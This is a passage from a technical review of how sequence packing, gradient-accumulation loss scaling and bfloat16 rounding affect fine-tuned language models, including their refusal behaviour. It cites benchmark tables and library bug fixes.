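Packing can change the finished model even when the loss for each pair is identical, because a packed batch can hold more pairs and the model then gets fewer updates. Wang and Hegde therefore compared models trained at several batch sizes. They ran DPO on an SFT version of Zephyr-7B with the UltraFeedback dataset and scored the results on MT-Bench.

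| Batch size setting | Packed, shared prompt | Ordinary format |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| 64 | 7.4 | 7.1 |
| 96 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| 128 | 7.0 | 7.1 |

The model scored 6.4 before DPO. Wang and Hegde conclude that packing does not harm performance, and the table shows no sign of a large loss in general helpfulness. But MT-Bench has only 80 prompts. Under the assumption used earlier for LongBench-Chat, the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of about 0.3, so a moderate loss could go undetected and the apparent gains could be due to chance.

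MT-Bench also doesn't measure whether a model still refuses harmful requests, because it tests ordinary tasks such as writing, reasoning and coding. A model that had come to refuse far fewer harmful requests could get the same score.

Later reports on packing in DPO, including Cho's, give even less evidence about behaviour. *Every FLOP Counts* (Ant Group's Ling Team, 2025) reports that packing made DPO 3.7 times as fast. That DPO training was partly meant to make the model less harmful, but the paper reports no comparison of the behaviour of models trained with and without packing.

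### Packed and padded models after SFT

*Packing Analysis* is the largest comparison for SFT, covering two sizes of LLaMA-3 and four datasets. Wang and colleagues kept the learning rate and the number of sequences per update the same, so the packed runs made far fewer updates. The table shows their results for the smallest and largest datasets, with packing that keeps conversations whole. The scores are averages over six tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following.

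| Model and dataset | Score, padded | Score, packed | Updates, padded | Updates, packed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, 69,000 conversations | 49.58 | 50.60 | 1,964 | 492 |
| 70B, 69,000 conversations | 61.50 | 65.92 | 2,943 | 741 |
| 8B, 1.2 million conversations | 54.30 | 55.05 | 33,064 | 5,104 |
| 70B, 1.2 million conversations | 66.12 | 67.54 | 49,596 | 7,653 |

This kind of packing raised the average for both models on all four datasets. Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to the greater variety of contexts that packing creates. The gains may also come from making fewer updates, since the models passed over the data three or four times and those trained with padding may have overfitted. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because packing changed attention, weights and the number of examples per update at the same time.

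The largest gain also seems to come partly from a problem with the padded run. On IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, the padded 70B model scored 51.8 after training on the smallest dataset, below the padded 8B model's 56.0. Packing raised the 70B model's score to 64.3, which accounts for nearly half of the gain in its average.

In *LIONs*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024) found a larger effect with Gemma-2b, a 2-billion-parameter model. They trained it on DEITA-10k, a set of 10,000 conversations, and computed the loss only on responses. On a group of reasoning and knowledge tests, the model averaged 48.3 after packed training and 43.6 after padded training, which was worse than its score of 46.5 before tuning.

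The two models may have learned from very different amounts of text. Yu and colleagues' dataset statistics imply an average of about 8,000 tokens per conversation in DEITA-10k, but they limited each sequence to 2,048. Padding cuts off everything beyond the limit, whereas packing without padding has to carry the rest over to another sequence. The advantage may therefore come from the extra text rather than from packing itself.

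Neither of these SFT comparisons included a test of refusals.

### Examples per update and harmful answers

There is some evidence that the number of examples per update affects refusals. It comes from studies that fine-tuned safety-trained models on harmless data, which often weakens refusals. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) gives results for Llama-2-7b-Chat after one pass over Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The table shows the percentage of 330 harmful requests that got a highly harmful answer, which was 0.3% before fine-tuning.

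| Learning rate | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 15.8 | 16.1 |
| 0.00005 | 46.4 | 37.9 | 31.5 | 34.2 |

Larger batches did less damage up to a batch size of 64. Above that, the differences are small enough to be noise. But with one pass over the data, a larger batch also means fewer updates, so these models may have kept more refusals simply because they learned less.

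Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, addressed this by giving models with slower-learning settings more passes over the data. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, another harmless instruction dataset, and counted an answer as unsafe if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases. By adjusting the batch size, learning rate, gradient accumulation and number of passes, they cut unsafe answers from 16.0% to 4.6% while MT-Bench scores stayed similar. When they varied accumulation separately, more accumulation also meant fewer unsafe answers, again with similar MT-Bench scores. Their results confirm that refusals can change greatly while MT-Bench scores, which Wang and Hegde offer as evidence for packing, remain stable.

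Two studies of fine-tuning on small, selected sets of harmless examples found similar effects of batch size. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024) found more harmful answers with batches of 10 or 20 than with batches of 50, and Guan and colleagues found that harmfulness peaked at batch sizes between 10 and 20.

Packing raises the number of examples per update even if the engineer leaves the batch size setting alone. In the smallest-dataset runs of *Packing Analysis*, it raised the number about fourfold. A similar increase in the Alpaca experiment, from 32 to 128 examples per update, lowered harmful answers by about 4 points at either learning rate, which gives a rough idea of the possible effect. Packing might help a model keep refusals it already has. But if the training is meant to teach refusals, packing could leave the model refusing less because it gets fewer updates.

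Engineers often raise the learning rate in proportion to the batch size. Wang and colleagues found, mainly from IFEval results, that this rule worked for padded training but not for packed training. The rule could also cancel any benefit of a larger batch for refusals. In the Alpaca experiment, a batch of 64 with the higher learning rate gave more harmful answers (31.5%) than a batch of 16 with the lower one (23.6%).

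Using fewer sequences to keep the number of examples per update the same, as Bai and colleagues did, is safer but becomes difficult when sequences are very long. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* describes SFT with 256 sequences of 131,072 tokens per update, or about 34 million tokens. If conversations averaged 1,000 tokens, each update would combine more than 30,000 of them, and even a single sequence would hold about 130.

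No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained the same model with and without packing and then compared refusals. Fraser and colleagues note that researchers have rarely studied how training settings affect the loss of safety, and that most run each experiment only once because of the cost. A useful test of packing would need several seeds and two packed versions, one with the usual number of sequences per update and one with fewer, so that each update covers as many examples as in the unpacked runs. The difference between the two packed versions would show how much of any change in refusals comes from the larger batches.

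## Gradient accumulation and the loss denominator

Gradient accumulation produces the same optimizer step as processing the whole batch at once, apart from rounding, if the trainer divides the loss by the right number. For several years, common training libraries divided by the wrong number. This mistake changes how much short responses, including many refusals, count toward the loss.

### When accumulation matches a large batch

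Suppose a trainer splits an SFT batch into $G$ micro-batches. Micro-batch $g$ has $N_g$ target tokens, and their losses add up to $S_g$. If the processor handled the whole batch at once, it would average over all the target tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}} = \frac{\sum_g S_g}{\sum_g N_g}.$$

A trainer that averages within each micro-batch and then averages the results computes a mean of means:

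$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{means}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_g \frac{S_g}{N_g}.$$

Dividing the summed loss once by $N$, the total number of target tokens, gives every token the weight $1/N$. Averaging the micro-batch means gives a token in micro-batch $g$ the weight $1/(G N_g)$, where $G$ is the number of micro-batches and $N_g$ is the number of target tokens in micro-batch $g$. The two methods give the same result for every set of losses only if all micro-batches have the same number of target tokens. Otherwise, averaging the means gives too much weight to tokens in the smaller micro-batches.

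For example, two refusals of 20 tokens each and two ordinary answers of 480 tokens each contain 1,000 target tokens in total. The table shows the refusals' share of the total weight.

| How the trainer splits the four examples | Mean of means | One division by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All four together | 4% | 4% |
| Two micro-batches, each with a refusal and an answer | 4% | 4% |
| Two micro-batches, refusals in one and answers in the other | 50% | 4% |
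| Four micro-batches of one example | 50% | 4% |

In the third row, one micro-batch has 40 target tokens and the other has 960. Averaging their mean losses gives each micro-batch half the weight, so a token in a refusal counts 12.5 times as much as it should and a token in an answer about half as much.

Length sorting maximizes this gap because it separates the short examples from the long ones. If the trainer paired these four examples at random, the refusals would share a micro-batch one time in three. Their weight would be 50% in those updates and 4% in the others, for reasons unrelated to their content.

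*Rethinking Length-Based Training* (Song, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured a related effect in a small model of speech tokens, trained from scratch with eight seeds. Without gradient accumulation, each batch produced one update, so the denominator varied between updates. The standard deviation of the number of tokens per batch was 3.8% of the mean in random batches and 30.9% when recordings were grouped by length. With grouping, a token from the shortest quarter of the recordings had about 2.9 times the weight of one from the longest quarter.

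Grouping the data by length in the first pass lowered the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 31.86 to 31.68. The gain disappeared when Song and colleagues divided every batch's loss by the same constant, so it seems to have come from the denominator rather than the sorting. Grouping by length in every pass raised perplexity by more than 1.2, but they did not repeat that test with the constant denominator.

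### The October 2024 fault

Unsloth, which develops software for fine-tuning on modest hardware, brought the problem to wide attention with its post *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024). The post credits a researcher named Zhaofeng with finding the problem in 2021 and Benjamin Marie with rediscovering it in October 2024. Both had seen a higher training loss with accumulation than with a full batch.

Unsloth reproduced this by training with 16 examples per update, in micro-batches of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16. The loss was higher with more accumulation steps. Other researchers had already found the same gap when they added gradients in 32 bits, which was evidence against the popular explanation that rounding errors built up during the addition. When Unsloth then removed the denominator, the loss curves matched, pointing to the denominator as the cause.

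The post also offers a proof that the faulty loss is always higher, but the proof assumes that every text has the same total loss, regardless of length. In general, the direction of the gap depends on whether short texts have a higher loss per token. Suppose the refusals in the example above have a mean loss of 1.2 per token and the answers 0.8. The mean of means is 1.0 and the correct value is 0.816. Swapping the two losses leaves the mean of means at 1.0 but raises the correct value to 1.184. A loss that looks normal or low therefore doesn't rule out the fault.

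To test whether the final weights differed, Unsloth trained one LoRA adapter (a small set of weights added to a frozen model) at each micro-batch size. The distance from the adapter trained on full batches rose from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as accumulation steps increased. Unsloth attributes 0.0068 of this distance to rounding alone. The fault therefore affected the weights more than rounding did, but Unsloth did not report any tests of how the model's behaviour changed.

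Unsloth released a fix on 15 October 2024 and reported two days later that it had worked with Hugging Face to correct that company's trainers. Hugging Face's current trainer counts the prediction targets in all the micro-batches before dividing the loss. A custom loss function has to use that count explicitly. Otherwise, the trainer divides by the number of accumulation steps, which brings the fault back if the custom loss averages over tokens.

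### Equal weight for tokens or for examples

In a Hacker News discussion of *Bugs in LLM Training*, one commenter called the old behaviour "a feature, not a bug", because it weighted every example equally, whereas the fix weights every token equally. Daniel Han, who co-wrote the post, answered that ordinary full-batch training already weights tokens equally, so the fix only makes gradient accumulation match it. Another commenter argued that the corrected loss maximizes the probability of the data, while the old one in effect raises some probabilities to arbitrary powers.

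Equal weight per example is a legitimate goal, and some developers deliberately choose it. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a model for agentic tasks, describes two stages of SFT. The first stage averages the loss over all output tokens. The second averages it within each conversation and then across conversations, so that long outputs dominate less. LongAlign and LongWriter, the two studies of long texts discussed under packing, also made opposite choices from each other.

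But the old code gave examples equal weight only incidentally, when each micro-batch held one example or several of the same length. With random micro-batches of eight, a refusal's weight depended on the seven examples beside it, which meets neither goal. A developer who wants equal weight per example can get it reliably from the per-example average described under packing.

However, one example per micro-batch is a common setting. The SFT runs in *When Data is the Algorithm*, for instance, used one example per processor and 16 accumulation steps on 8 processors, or 128 examples per update. The software for those runs used a summed loss, so it did not have the fault, but faulty code would weight examples equally in that arrangement. In the packing section's example of 60-token refusals among 600-token answers, a developer who updated the library to fix the fault and changed nothing else would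 cut the refusals' share of the weight from 6% to 0.6%.

It is unknown whether that makes a model less likely to refuse, because none of the work on this fault compared refusals before and after the correction. *Tulu 3* (2024), Ai2's report on a fully open post-training recipe, gives indirect evidence in both directions. Removing the safety datasets from SFT, which amounts to giving them no weight, lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's average safety score from 93.1 to 74.7 and left most other scores about the same. But the model that scored 93.1 was trained with a loss that weights tokens equally, so equal token weight is compatible with strong refusal training, at least if the dataset has enough safety examples.

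### Tülu 3's summed loss

Ai2's researchers found the fault independently after noticing, early in the project, that their SFT models performed worse than models trained with other software, such as code for Google's TPU processors. They traced the gap largely to Hugging Face's Transformers library, which computed the mean of means when it accumulated gradients. The same error occurred when several processors each averaged the loss over their own examples.

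They solved this by training on the summed loss without dividing it. The sum is the same however the trainer splits the batch, as long as it also adds the results from different processors instead of averaging them. Of the several learning rates and loss types they tried on Llama 3.0 with an older dataset, a summed loss with a learning rate of 0.000005 worked best. They also report that weighting tokens equally generally improved performance on their early data mixtures.

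Summing the loss over many thousands of tokens gives a much larger gradient than averaging it. Plain SGD would need a correspondingly smaller learning rate, but Adam needs much less adjustment because a constant factor in the gradient largely cancels out of its steps.

The variation between updates doesn't cancel. If the trainer divides each update's loss by its own token count, a token in an update with few tokens counts for more than one in an update with many. Correcting the accumulation fault with a single division therefore makes tokens equal only within an update. A summed loss removes the difference between updates too, as the constant denominator did in the experiment by Song and colleagues, because it gives tokens the same coefficient throughout training. This matters most with length sorting, which can fill whole updates with short or long examples.

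### How much the faults cost

*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) has the best measurement of the fault's effect on finished models. The researchers were checking why several new ways of combining SFT with reinforcement learning seemed to beat the usual method of SFT followed by reinforcement learning, and they found two faults in the software behind the SFT baselines.

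One was the mean of means, found in the training libraries OpenRLHF and LLaMA-Factory and in early versions of verl. Limozin and colleagues suggest that the code came from pretraining, where packing gives every micro-batch the same number of tokens, so the fault has no effect. The developers of verl corrected it in November 2025, but the other two libraries still had it when the study appeared in April 2026.

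The other fault, introduced in September 2024, was in DeepSpeed, a library for training on many processors. When an engineer kept the optimizer's data on the CPU to save memory, DeepSpeed copied over only the first micro-batch's gradient. With eight micro-batches per update, seven eighths of the examples would have had no influence on the weights.

Limozin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions, using three seeds for each version of the code. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests and one general-knowledge test, with the standard deviation across seeds.

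| Training code | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both faults | 48.3 ± 0.8 |
| Averaging corrected | 49.1 ± 0.9 |
| Lost gradients corrected | 53.4 ± 0.4 |
| Both corrected | 54.0 ± 0.2 |
| verl, after its own correction | 53.8 ± 0.1 |

Correcting the averaging added 0.8 points in one comparison and 0.6 in the other. With three seeds, the 0.8-point gain could easily be due to chance. The 0.6-point gain is somewhat clearer because the scores varied less. The correction also made the logged loss much steadier. The lost gradients did far more damage than the averaging error. With both faults corrected, ordinary SFT followed by reinforcement learning beat all the newer methods on mathematics.

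These results probably understate the denominator's effect in a general dataset. Every example was a mathematics problem with a worked solution, so there was no group of very short responses that the fault could overweight. For preference tuning, the DeepSpeed fault may be the greater concern. It affected any library that used this memory-saving option, whatever the loss, including the Hugging Face library that many developers use for DPO. A DPO run with that option could have trained on only a fraction of its pairs, even though all of them were counted in the log.

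### Other scaling faults in 2025 and 2026

Developers keep finding errors in how libraries scale accumulated losses. Some of these errors change the relative weight of examples, while others change only the overall size of the gradient.

*fix qwen3 vl gradient accumulation* (mmathew23, November 2025) corrected a case in which Unsloth and Transformers both scaled down the loss. Unsloth had already applied the right denominator, but Transformers then divided again by the number of accumulation steps for Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and some other models. With eight steps, the gradient was eight times too small. Every token's contribution shrank by the same factor, so the balance between refusals and other answers stayed the same, and Adam would have cancelled most of the change.

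The 2026 Transformers code change *Fix num_items_in_batch over-counting for causal LM losses* corrected the token count. The first token of a sequence is never a prediction target, but the library could count it as one. For a 500-token sequence, the error is about 0.2%. Like the double scaling, it affects all tokens in an update equally.

An error in DeepSpeed was more serious because it changed the gradient's direction as well as its size, so Adam couldn't cancel it. Some losses combine two passes through the same model, one through DeepSpeed's wrapper and one directly. Tanaka explains in *Fix shared loss gradient accumulation* that the library divided only the wrapped part by the number of accumulation steps. With eight steps, the direct part counted eight times as much as intended relative to the wrapped part.

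Fireworks, a company that offers model training as a service, warns users about another way to divide twice. Its server can divide the accumulated gradient by the total number of tokens, which requires the user's loss function to return a sum. If the function returns a mean instead, the server adds up the micro-batch means and divides the result by the token count. The gradient is then far too small, and it weights examples the same way the original 2024 fault did.

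When training runs on several processors, they must also exchange counts to get the correct total, since each starts with only its own. *Online Dynamic Batching with Formal Guarantees for LLM Training* (2026) describes a system in which the number of examples varies between processors. The system can scale gradients by the number of examples, an estimated number of tokens or the exact number of tokens. The exact option sometimes needs a second exchange of counts.

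An engineer can catch most of these faults with a short test. The engineer takes one batch with very unequal lengths, computes its gradient in 32 bits as a single micro-batch and again as several, and compares the two results before the optimizer step. They should agree almost to the last digits. Equal-length examples would hide the 2024 fault, and comparing the weights after an Adam step could hide a wrong overall scale. If the memory-saving options are switched on, the engineer also needs to check the gradient that reaches the optimizer.

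### DPO and the claim that it is length-normalized

DPO avoids the 2024 fault in the usual case because its loss is an average over pairs. If each of $G$ micro-batches holds $b$ pairs with losses $\ell_{gj}$, then

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\frac{1}{b}\sum_{j=1}^{b}\ell_{gj} = \frac{1}{Gb}\sum_{g,j}\ell_{gj},$$

which is the mean over the whole batch, whatever the lengths of the responses. As with packing, the fault can return if micro-batches hold different numbers of pairs, unless the trainer divides once by the total number of pairs, as Fireworks does by default.

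A small calculation shows why DPO is not length-normalized, although *When Data is the Algorithm* calls it "inherently length-normalized" (see the discussion of length sorting). Suppose the chosen response is a 40-token refusal, and training has raised the log-probability of each of its tokens by 0.05 relative to the reference model and lowered that of each token in the rejected response by 0.05. The table compares the standard DPO loss with the length-normalized variant from *Tulu 3*, which divides each response's log-probability ratio by the number of tokens in that response. Each loss uses a typical value of $\beta$.

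| Length of rejected response | Standard DPO margin ($\beta = 0.1$) | Loss | Normalized margin ($\beta = 5$) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tokens | 0.1 × (2 + 2) = 0.4 | 0.51 | 5 × (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 400 tokens | 0.1 × (2 + 20) = 2.2 | 0.11 | 5 × (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.5 | 0.47 |

The per-token changes are the same in both rows, but the standard loss falls to about a fifth when the rejected response is longer. A length-normalized loss would not change. *DPO Unchained* (2025), a theoretical study of DPO and its variants, treats length normalization as a later addition to DPO.

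The variant can also produce a different model. *Tulu 3* reports that one standard DPO run on the UltraFeedback dataset averaged 55.2, slightly below the 55.7 of the model before DPO. Six runs with the normalized loss ranged from 46.8 to 57.3, depending on the settings. This doesn't show that normalization is better, because its best score came from six runs and the standard loss had only one. Developers still need to state which loss they used.

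### Losses that depend on the rest of the micro-batch

For some losses, an example's contribution depends on the other examples in its micro-batch. The table lists the main cases, assuming that every micro-batch holds the same number of examples and that the trainer averages the results.

| Loss | Does accumulation match the large batch? |
|---|---|
| SFT, averaged over tokens | Only if token counts are equal |
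| SFT, averaged within each example first | Yes |
| DPO, standard or length-normalized | Yes |
| GRPO, averaged within each answer first | Yes |
| GRPO, averaged over tokens | Only if token counts are equal |
| GRPO, divided by a fixed maximum length | Yes |
| KTO | Not in general |
| Load balancing in mixture-of-experts models | Not in general |

GRPO originally averaged the loss over the tokens of each answer and then over answers. Many trainers now average over all tokens instead. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical problems in reinforcement learning, warns that this choice, which is one line of code, can determine whether a model drifts towards concise answers, because long answers dominate an average over tokens.

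Gradient accumulation can change the balance between short and long answers even when the loss code stays the same. Suppose a 50-token refusal has an advantage of +1 and a 450-token harmful answer has −1. In one micro-batch, the refusal gets 10% of the weight and the harmful answer 90%. If they fall into separate micro-batches and the trainer averages the micro-batch means, each gets 50%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the balance can flip in this way. Dividing once by the total number of tokens across the micro-batches solves the problem, as in SFT. Dividing by a fixed maximum length, which the textbook also describes, works too, because a constant does not depend on the other answers.

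KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization) is harder to correct. It trains on single responses labelled good or bad, and compares each response's change in log-probability since the start of training, $\Delta(y)$, with a reference point $z$. The reference point is an estimate of how far the model as a whole has diverged from the reference model. To save compute, the trainer typically estimates $z$ by pairing each prompt in the micro-batch with the response to a different prompt, averaging $\Delta$ over these mismatched pairs, and replacing a negative average with 0.

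A good response then affects the weights in proportion to $\sigma(u)\,(1-\sigma(u))$, where $u = \beta(\Delta - z)$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\Delta = 20$, this is 0.25 if $z$ is 20 but only 0.105 if $z$ is 0. A difference of 2 in $z$ would hardly matter. Small micro-batches make the estimate of $z$ noisier, and length sorting could make it systematically different for short and long responses, because $\Delta$ is a sum over tokens. To fix this, the trainer would have to estimate $z$ from the whole batch before computing any gradients, since no choice of denominator corrects it.

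A similar problem affects mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks called experts. Developers often add a penalty to stop the router from overusing some of them. A common form, for $E$ experts, is

$$E\sum_{i=1}^{E} f_i P_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the share of tokens sent to expert $i$ and $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives to that expert. Because the penalty multiplies two averages, the mean over micro-batches can differ from the value for the whole batch. Suppose there are two experts, and every token in one micro-batch goes to the first with probability 1, while every token in an equally large micro-batch goes to the second. Each micro-batch has a penalty of 2, the worst possible value. For the whole batch the penalty is 1, which indicates perfect balance.

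Accumulation can therefore push the router to spread each micro-batch's tokens across experts even when the overall load is already balanced. Length sorting may increase this pressure by grouping similar examples. If a micro-batch contains only refusals, for instance, sending them to the same few experts raises the penalty.

### Accumulating or alternating preferred and rejected answers

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Accumulation in RLHF*, by Boris Shigida and Jiatong Yu of Princeton (April 2025), compares accumulation with taking separate steps instead of with a large batch. GRPO makes good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. A trainer usually adds the gradients from both and takes one step, but it can also take one step on the good answers and another on the bad ones.

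Their derivation uses the same expansion as the earlier account of data order. Let $\mathcal{L}^+$ be the loss that makes preferred answers more likely and $\mathcal{L}^-$ the one that makes rejected answers less likely, with gradients $g_+$ and $g_-$ and Hessians $H_+$ and $H_-$. One combined step leads to $\theta - \eta(g_+ + g_-)$. Two separate steps, starting with $\mathcal{L}^-$, lead to approximately

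$$\theta - \eta(g_+ + g_-) + \eta^2 H_+ g_-.$$

If the trainer chooses at random which loss comes first, the average extra term is

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\left(H_+ g_- + H_- g_+\right) = \frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla\left(g_+\cdot g_-\right).$$

The product $g_+\cdot g_-$ is large when the two gradients point the same way. Alternating steps therefore nudge the weights towards places where learning the preferred answers and unlearning the rejected ones require similar changes, which a combined step does not do. Shigida and Yu extend the calculation to a longer series of $B$ random batches, where other second-order terms also appear and the alignment term shrinks in proportion to $1/B$. They expect the alignment term to be small but noticeable in reinforcement learning, where they put $B$ at 32 or less.

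They also suggest why the nudge might help. Preferred and rejected answers often share much of their wording, so lowering the probability of one can lower that of the other. Alternating updates would favour weights at which this conflict is weaker.

The preliminary experiment fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K's school math problems. GPT-4o wrote the preferred solutions, and the rejected ones contained deliberate errors. Training soon diverged with combined updates but not with alternating ones. The product of the gradients fell in both runs, but more slowly with alternating updates, as the derivation predicts.

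The two runs also differed in learning rate. Shigida and Yu intended to use $\eta/\sqrt{2}$, or about $0.71\eta$, for the alternating updates, but acknowledge that the run used $0.5\eta$, which they call "not ideal". A lower learning rate can itself prevent or delay divergence, so the experiment cannot show that alternating made the difference. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Accumulation*, another version of the note, Yu (2025) also points out that the derivation holds only for SGD, whereas the experiment used a form of Adam with a batch size of 8.

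The training objective was also unusually prone to collapse, because it kept lowering the probability of the rejected solutions without limit. The result may not carry over to DPO, which reduces a pair's influence once the model ranks it correctly by a wide margin. The experiment did not cover refusals.

If the effect is real, it matters for the choice between accumulating gradients and updating more often with small batches. It doesn't distinguish accumulation from a large batch, since both combine the gradients before the step. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) found that small batches, down to a single example, train stably if the engineer adjusts how long past gradients influence Adam's updates, and that they perform at least as well as large ones for the same computation. The paper recommends against accumulation except when training several copies of a model on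 multiple devices. But giving up accumulation also changes the number of updates, and in the fine-tuning experiments by Kim and colleagues, more accumulation went with fewer unsafe answers.

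## Small updates lost to rounding in bfloat16

Besides causing random differences between runs, rounding can systematically hold training back, because bfloat16 cannot store very small changes to a weight. Preference tuning is especially prone to this problem because its learning rates are so low, often one millionth or less.

Adam divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, so the learning rate roughly sets how far the weight moves at each step, whether its gradients are large or small.

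### A step too small to store

Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, and rounding to the nearest one discards any change smaller than half that gap, about 0.000061. If the learning rate is 0.0000005, a single step is about 122 times too small to change the weight. Whether such steps can add up depends on whether the trainer keeps master weights, a 32-bit copy that can store them. The table shows how the weight changes when every step is in the same direction.

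| Steps taken | Weight stored only in bfloat16 | 32-bit master weight | 16-bit copy of the master |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unchanged | Up by 0.0000005 | Unchanged |
| About 122 | Unchanged | Up by 0.000061 | Moves to the next value |
| 10,000 | Unchanged | Up by 0.005 | 41 values higher |

Without master weights, these updates are lost for good, because each step starts again from the same rounded value. Master weights keep every update, but the 16-bit copy used to compute the loss changes only once the updates add up to enough to change the rounded value. If the developer releases the model in 16 bits, the released weights omit any updates whose sum is still too small.

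The steps rarely all point the same way. If each step's direction were random, the master weight would typically need about 122², or 15,000, steps to drift half the gap between adjacent bfloat16 values.

Larger weights need larger updates to change. Rounding always discards an update smaller than 1/512 of the weight, and for some weights it discards updates up to 1/256 of the weight. A step of 0.0000005 can therefore change only weights smaller than about 0.00024. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that about 95% of weights were larger than 0.0008 in five language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

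### How many weights change

Before researchers agreed on the cause, they had noticed that reinforcement learning and preference tuning leave most of a model's weights unchanged. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models before and after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning and preference tuning left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. In the Tulu 3 models, DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged at 8 billion parameters and 95.2% at 70 billion.

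Earlier researchers counted two bfloat16 values as equal if they differed by 0.00001 or less. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Path Not Taken* that a fixed tolerance is unreliable because the gap between neighboring bfloat16 values depends on the size of the weight. Their own test was equivalent to checking whether the stored bits were identical. By that test, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, while SFT left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged.

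The tolerance probably explains only a small part of the difference between the two ranges. It can hide changes only in weights smaller than about 0.002, which make up roughly a tenth of the weights in models like those Miahi and Belilovsky measured. The two groups also examined different models, and the lowest figures in the recount come from unusually long training runs.

Miahi and Belilovsky compared the 16-bit weights after each step instead of only at the start and end of training. At a learning rate of 0.000003, about 99% of weights did not change at each step, although about 99% had a non-zero gradient. This is compatible with the lower figures for whole runs, since different weights can change at different steps. They predicted from the sizes of the weights alone that 95% to 98% would stay the same at each step. They attribute the difference between the predicted and observed shares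 partly to gradients that keep changing sign.

### Where the explanations disagree

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to the training data. They argue that a model needs to change little if it already assigns high probability to the training text. As evidence, they report that DPO left only about 7% of weights unchanged when the preference data were unlike what the model would write. They describe most of the unchanged weights as untouched by training. Miahi and Belilovsky measured dense gradients, which contradicts that description and suggests that the cause is low learning rates combined with rounding.

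Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding makes the pattern more visible, but that the pattern comes from the structure of the pretrained model, which steers reinforcement learning towards certain weights. They point out that rounding alone cannot explain why a weight stays the same for a whole run. The software they examined adds up updates in 32 bits, so a weight pushed steadily in one direction would eventually cross to the next 16-bit value.

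This is a good argument, but some of Zhu and colleagues' other evidence also fits the rounding explanation. In five runs from the same starting model, the overlap between the sets of changed weights was 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.43 expected by chance. Rounding would produce some overlap anyway, because all five runs started with the same small weights, which change most easily. In another test, they rotated or rearranged some layers without changing what the model computed, and the overlap in those layers fell to chance. But rotating a layer also changes which of its weights are small, so the test does not separate the two explanations.

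The accounts are partly compatible. Rounding determines how far a weight must move before its stored value changes, while the data and the model determine which weights move consistently enough to cross that threshold. Under either account, the number of unchanged 16-bit weights is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed.

### Why hidden updates can still matter

Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, give an example of how changes too small to register in 16 bits can together have a large effect on behaviour. They took one optimizer step on 64 logic puzzles with a learning rate of 0.000001. The 32-bit model's score rose from 0.17 to 0.84, while the rounded copy's score stayed at 0.19 over three steps.

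In ordinary reinforcement learning, the rounded copy generates the answers the model learns from. Gao and Gao estimate that in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this copy lagged 50 to 150 steps behind the master weights. By the end of training, the saved 32-bit model could score 12 to 50 points below its 16-bit copy, because training had rewarded only the copy's answers. Refusal rates measured on the saved master weights may therefore not match those of the 16-bit model that users get, even though both files come from the same run.

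*Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this rounding slows learning. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 98.8% of the 16-bit weights still had their original values after four steps. The researchers then simulated versions of bfloat16 with one, two or three extra mantissa bits, and the model learned faster with each added bit. Since only the format changed, this is good evidence that coarse rounding contributed to the slow learning.

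In Gao and Gao's experiments, models trained with ordinary rounding started behind on competition mathematics but usually caught up. The damage was more lasting on one kind of logic puzzle, where accuracy peaked at 57% and then fell to 33% by the end of training.

### Training without a 32-bit copy

Some engineers drop the master weights to save memory. With Adam, training stores four numbers for each weight: the weight itself, its gradient and two running averages. For a model with 8 billion parameters, these take about 64 GB in bfloat16 and 128 GB in float32.

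The most careful test of the effects of this rounding comes from robot control. Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, fine-tuned SmolVLA (0.45 billion parameters) and π0.5 (4.1 billion), two models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Singh trained each with nearly all of its trainable weights in bfloat16, as a popular robotics library does or recommends, and again with all of them in float32. Both versions did most of their computation in bfloat16, but Adam's running averages used the same format as the weights, so the averages also differed between versions. Singh did not test the two differences separately, though in a simulation the 16-bit averages changed Adam's mean step by less than 0.2%.

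Every 100 steps, Singh measured the share of bfloat16 weights that an update left unchanged. It was at least 79% in every run without the 32-bit copy, and above 96% in all the π0.5 runs. With the copy, an update left at most 0.2% of SmolVLA's weights unchanged.

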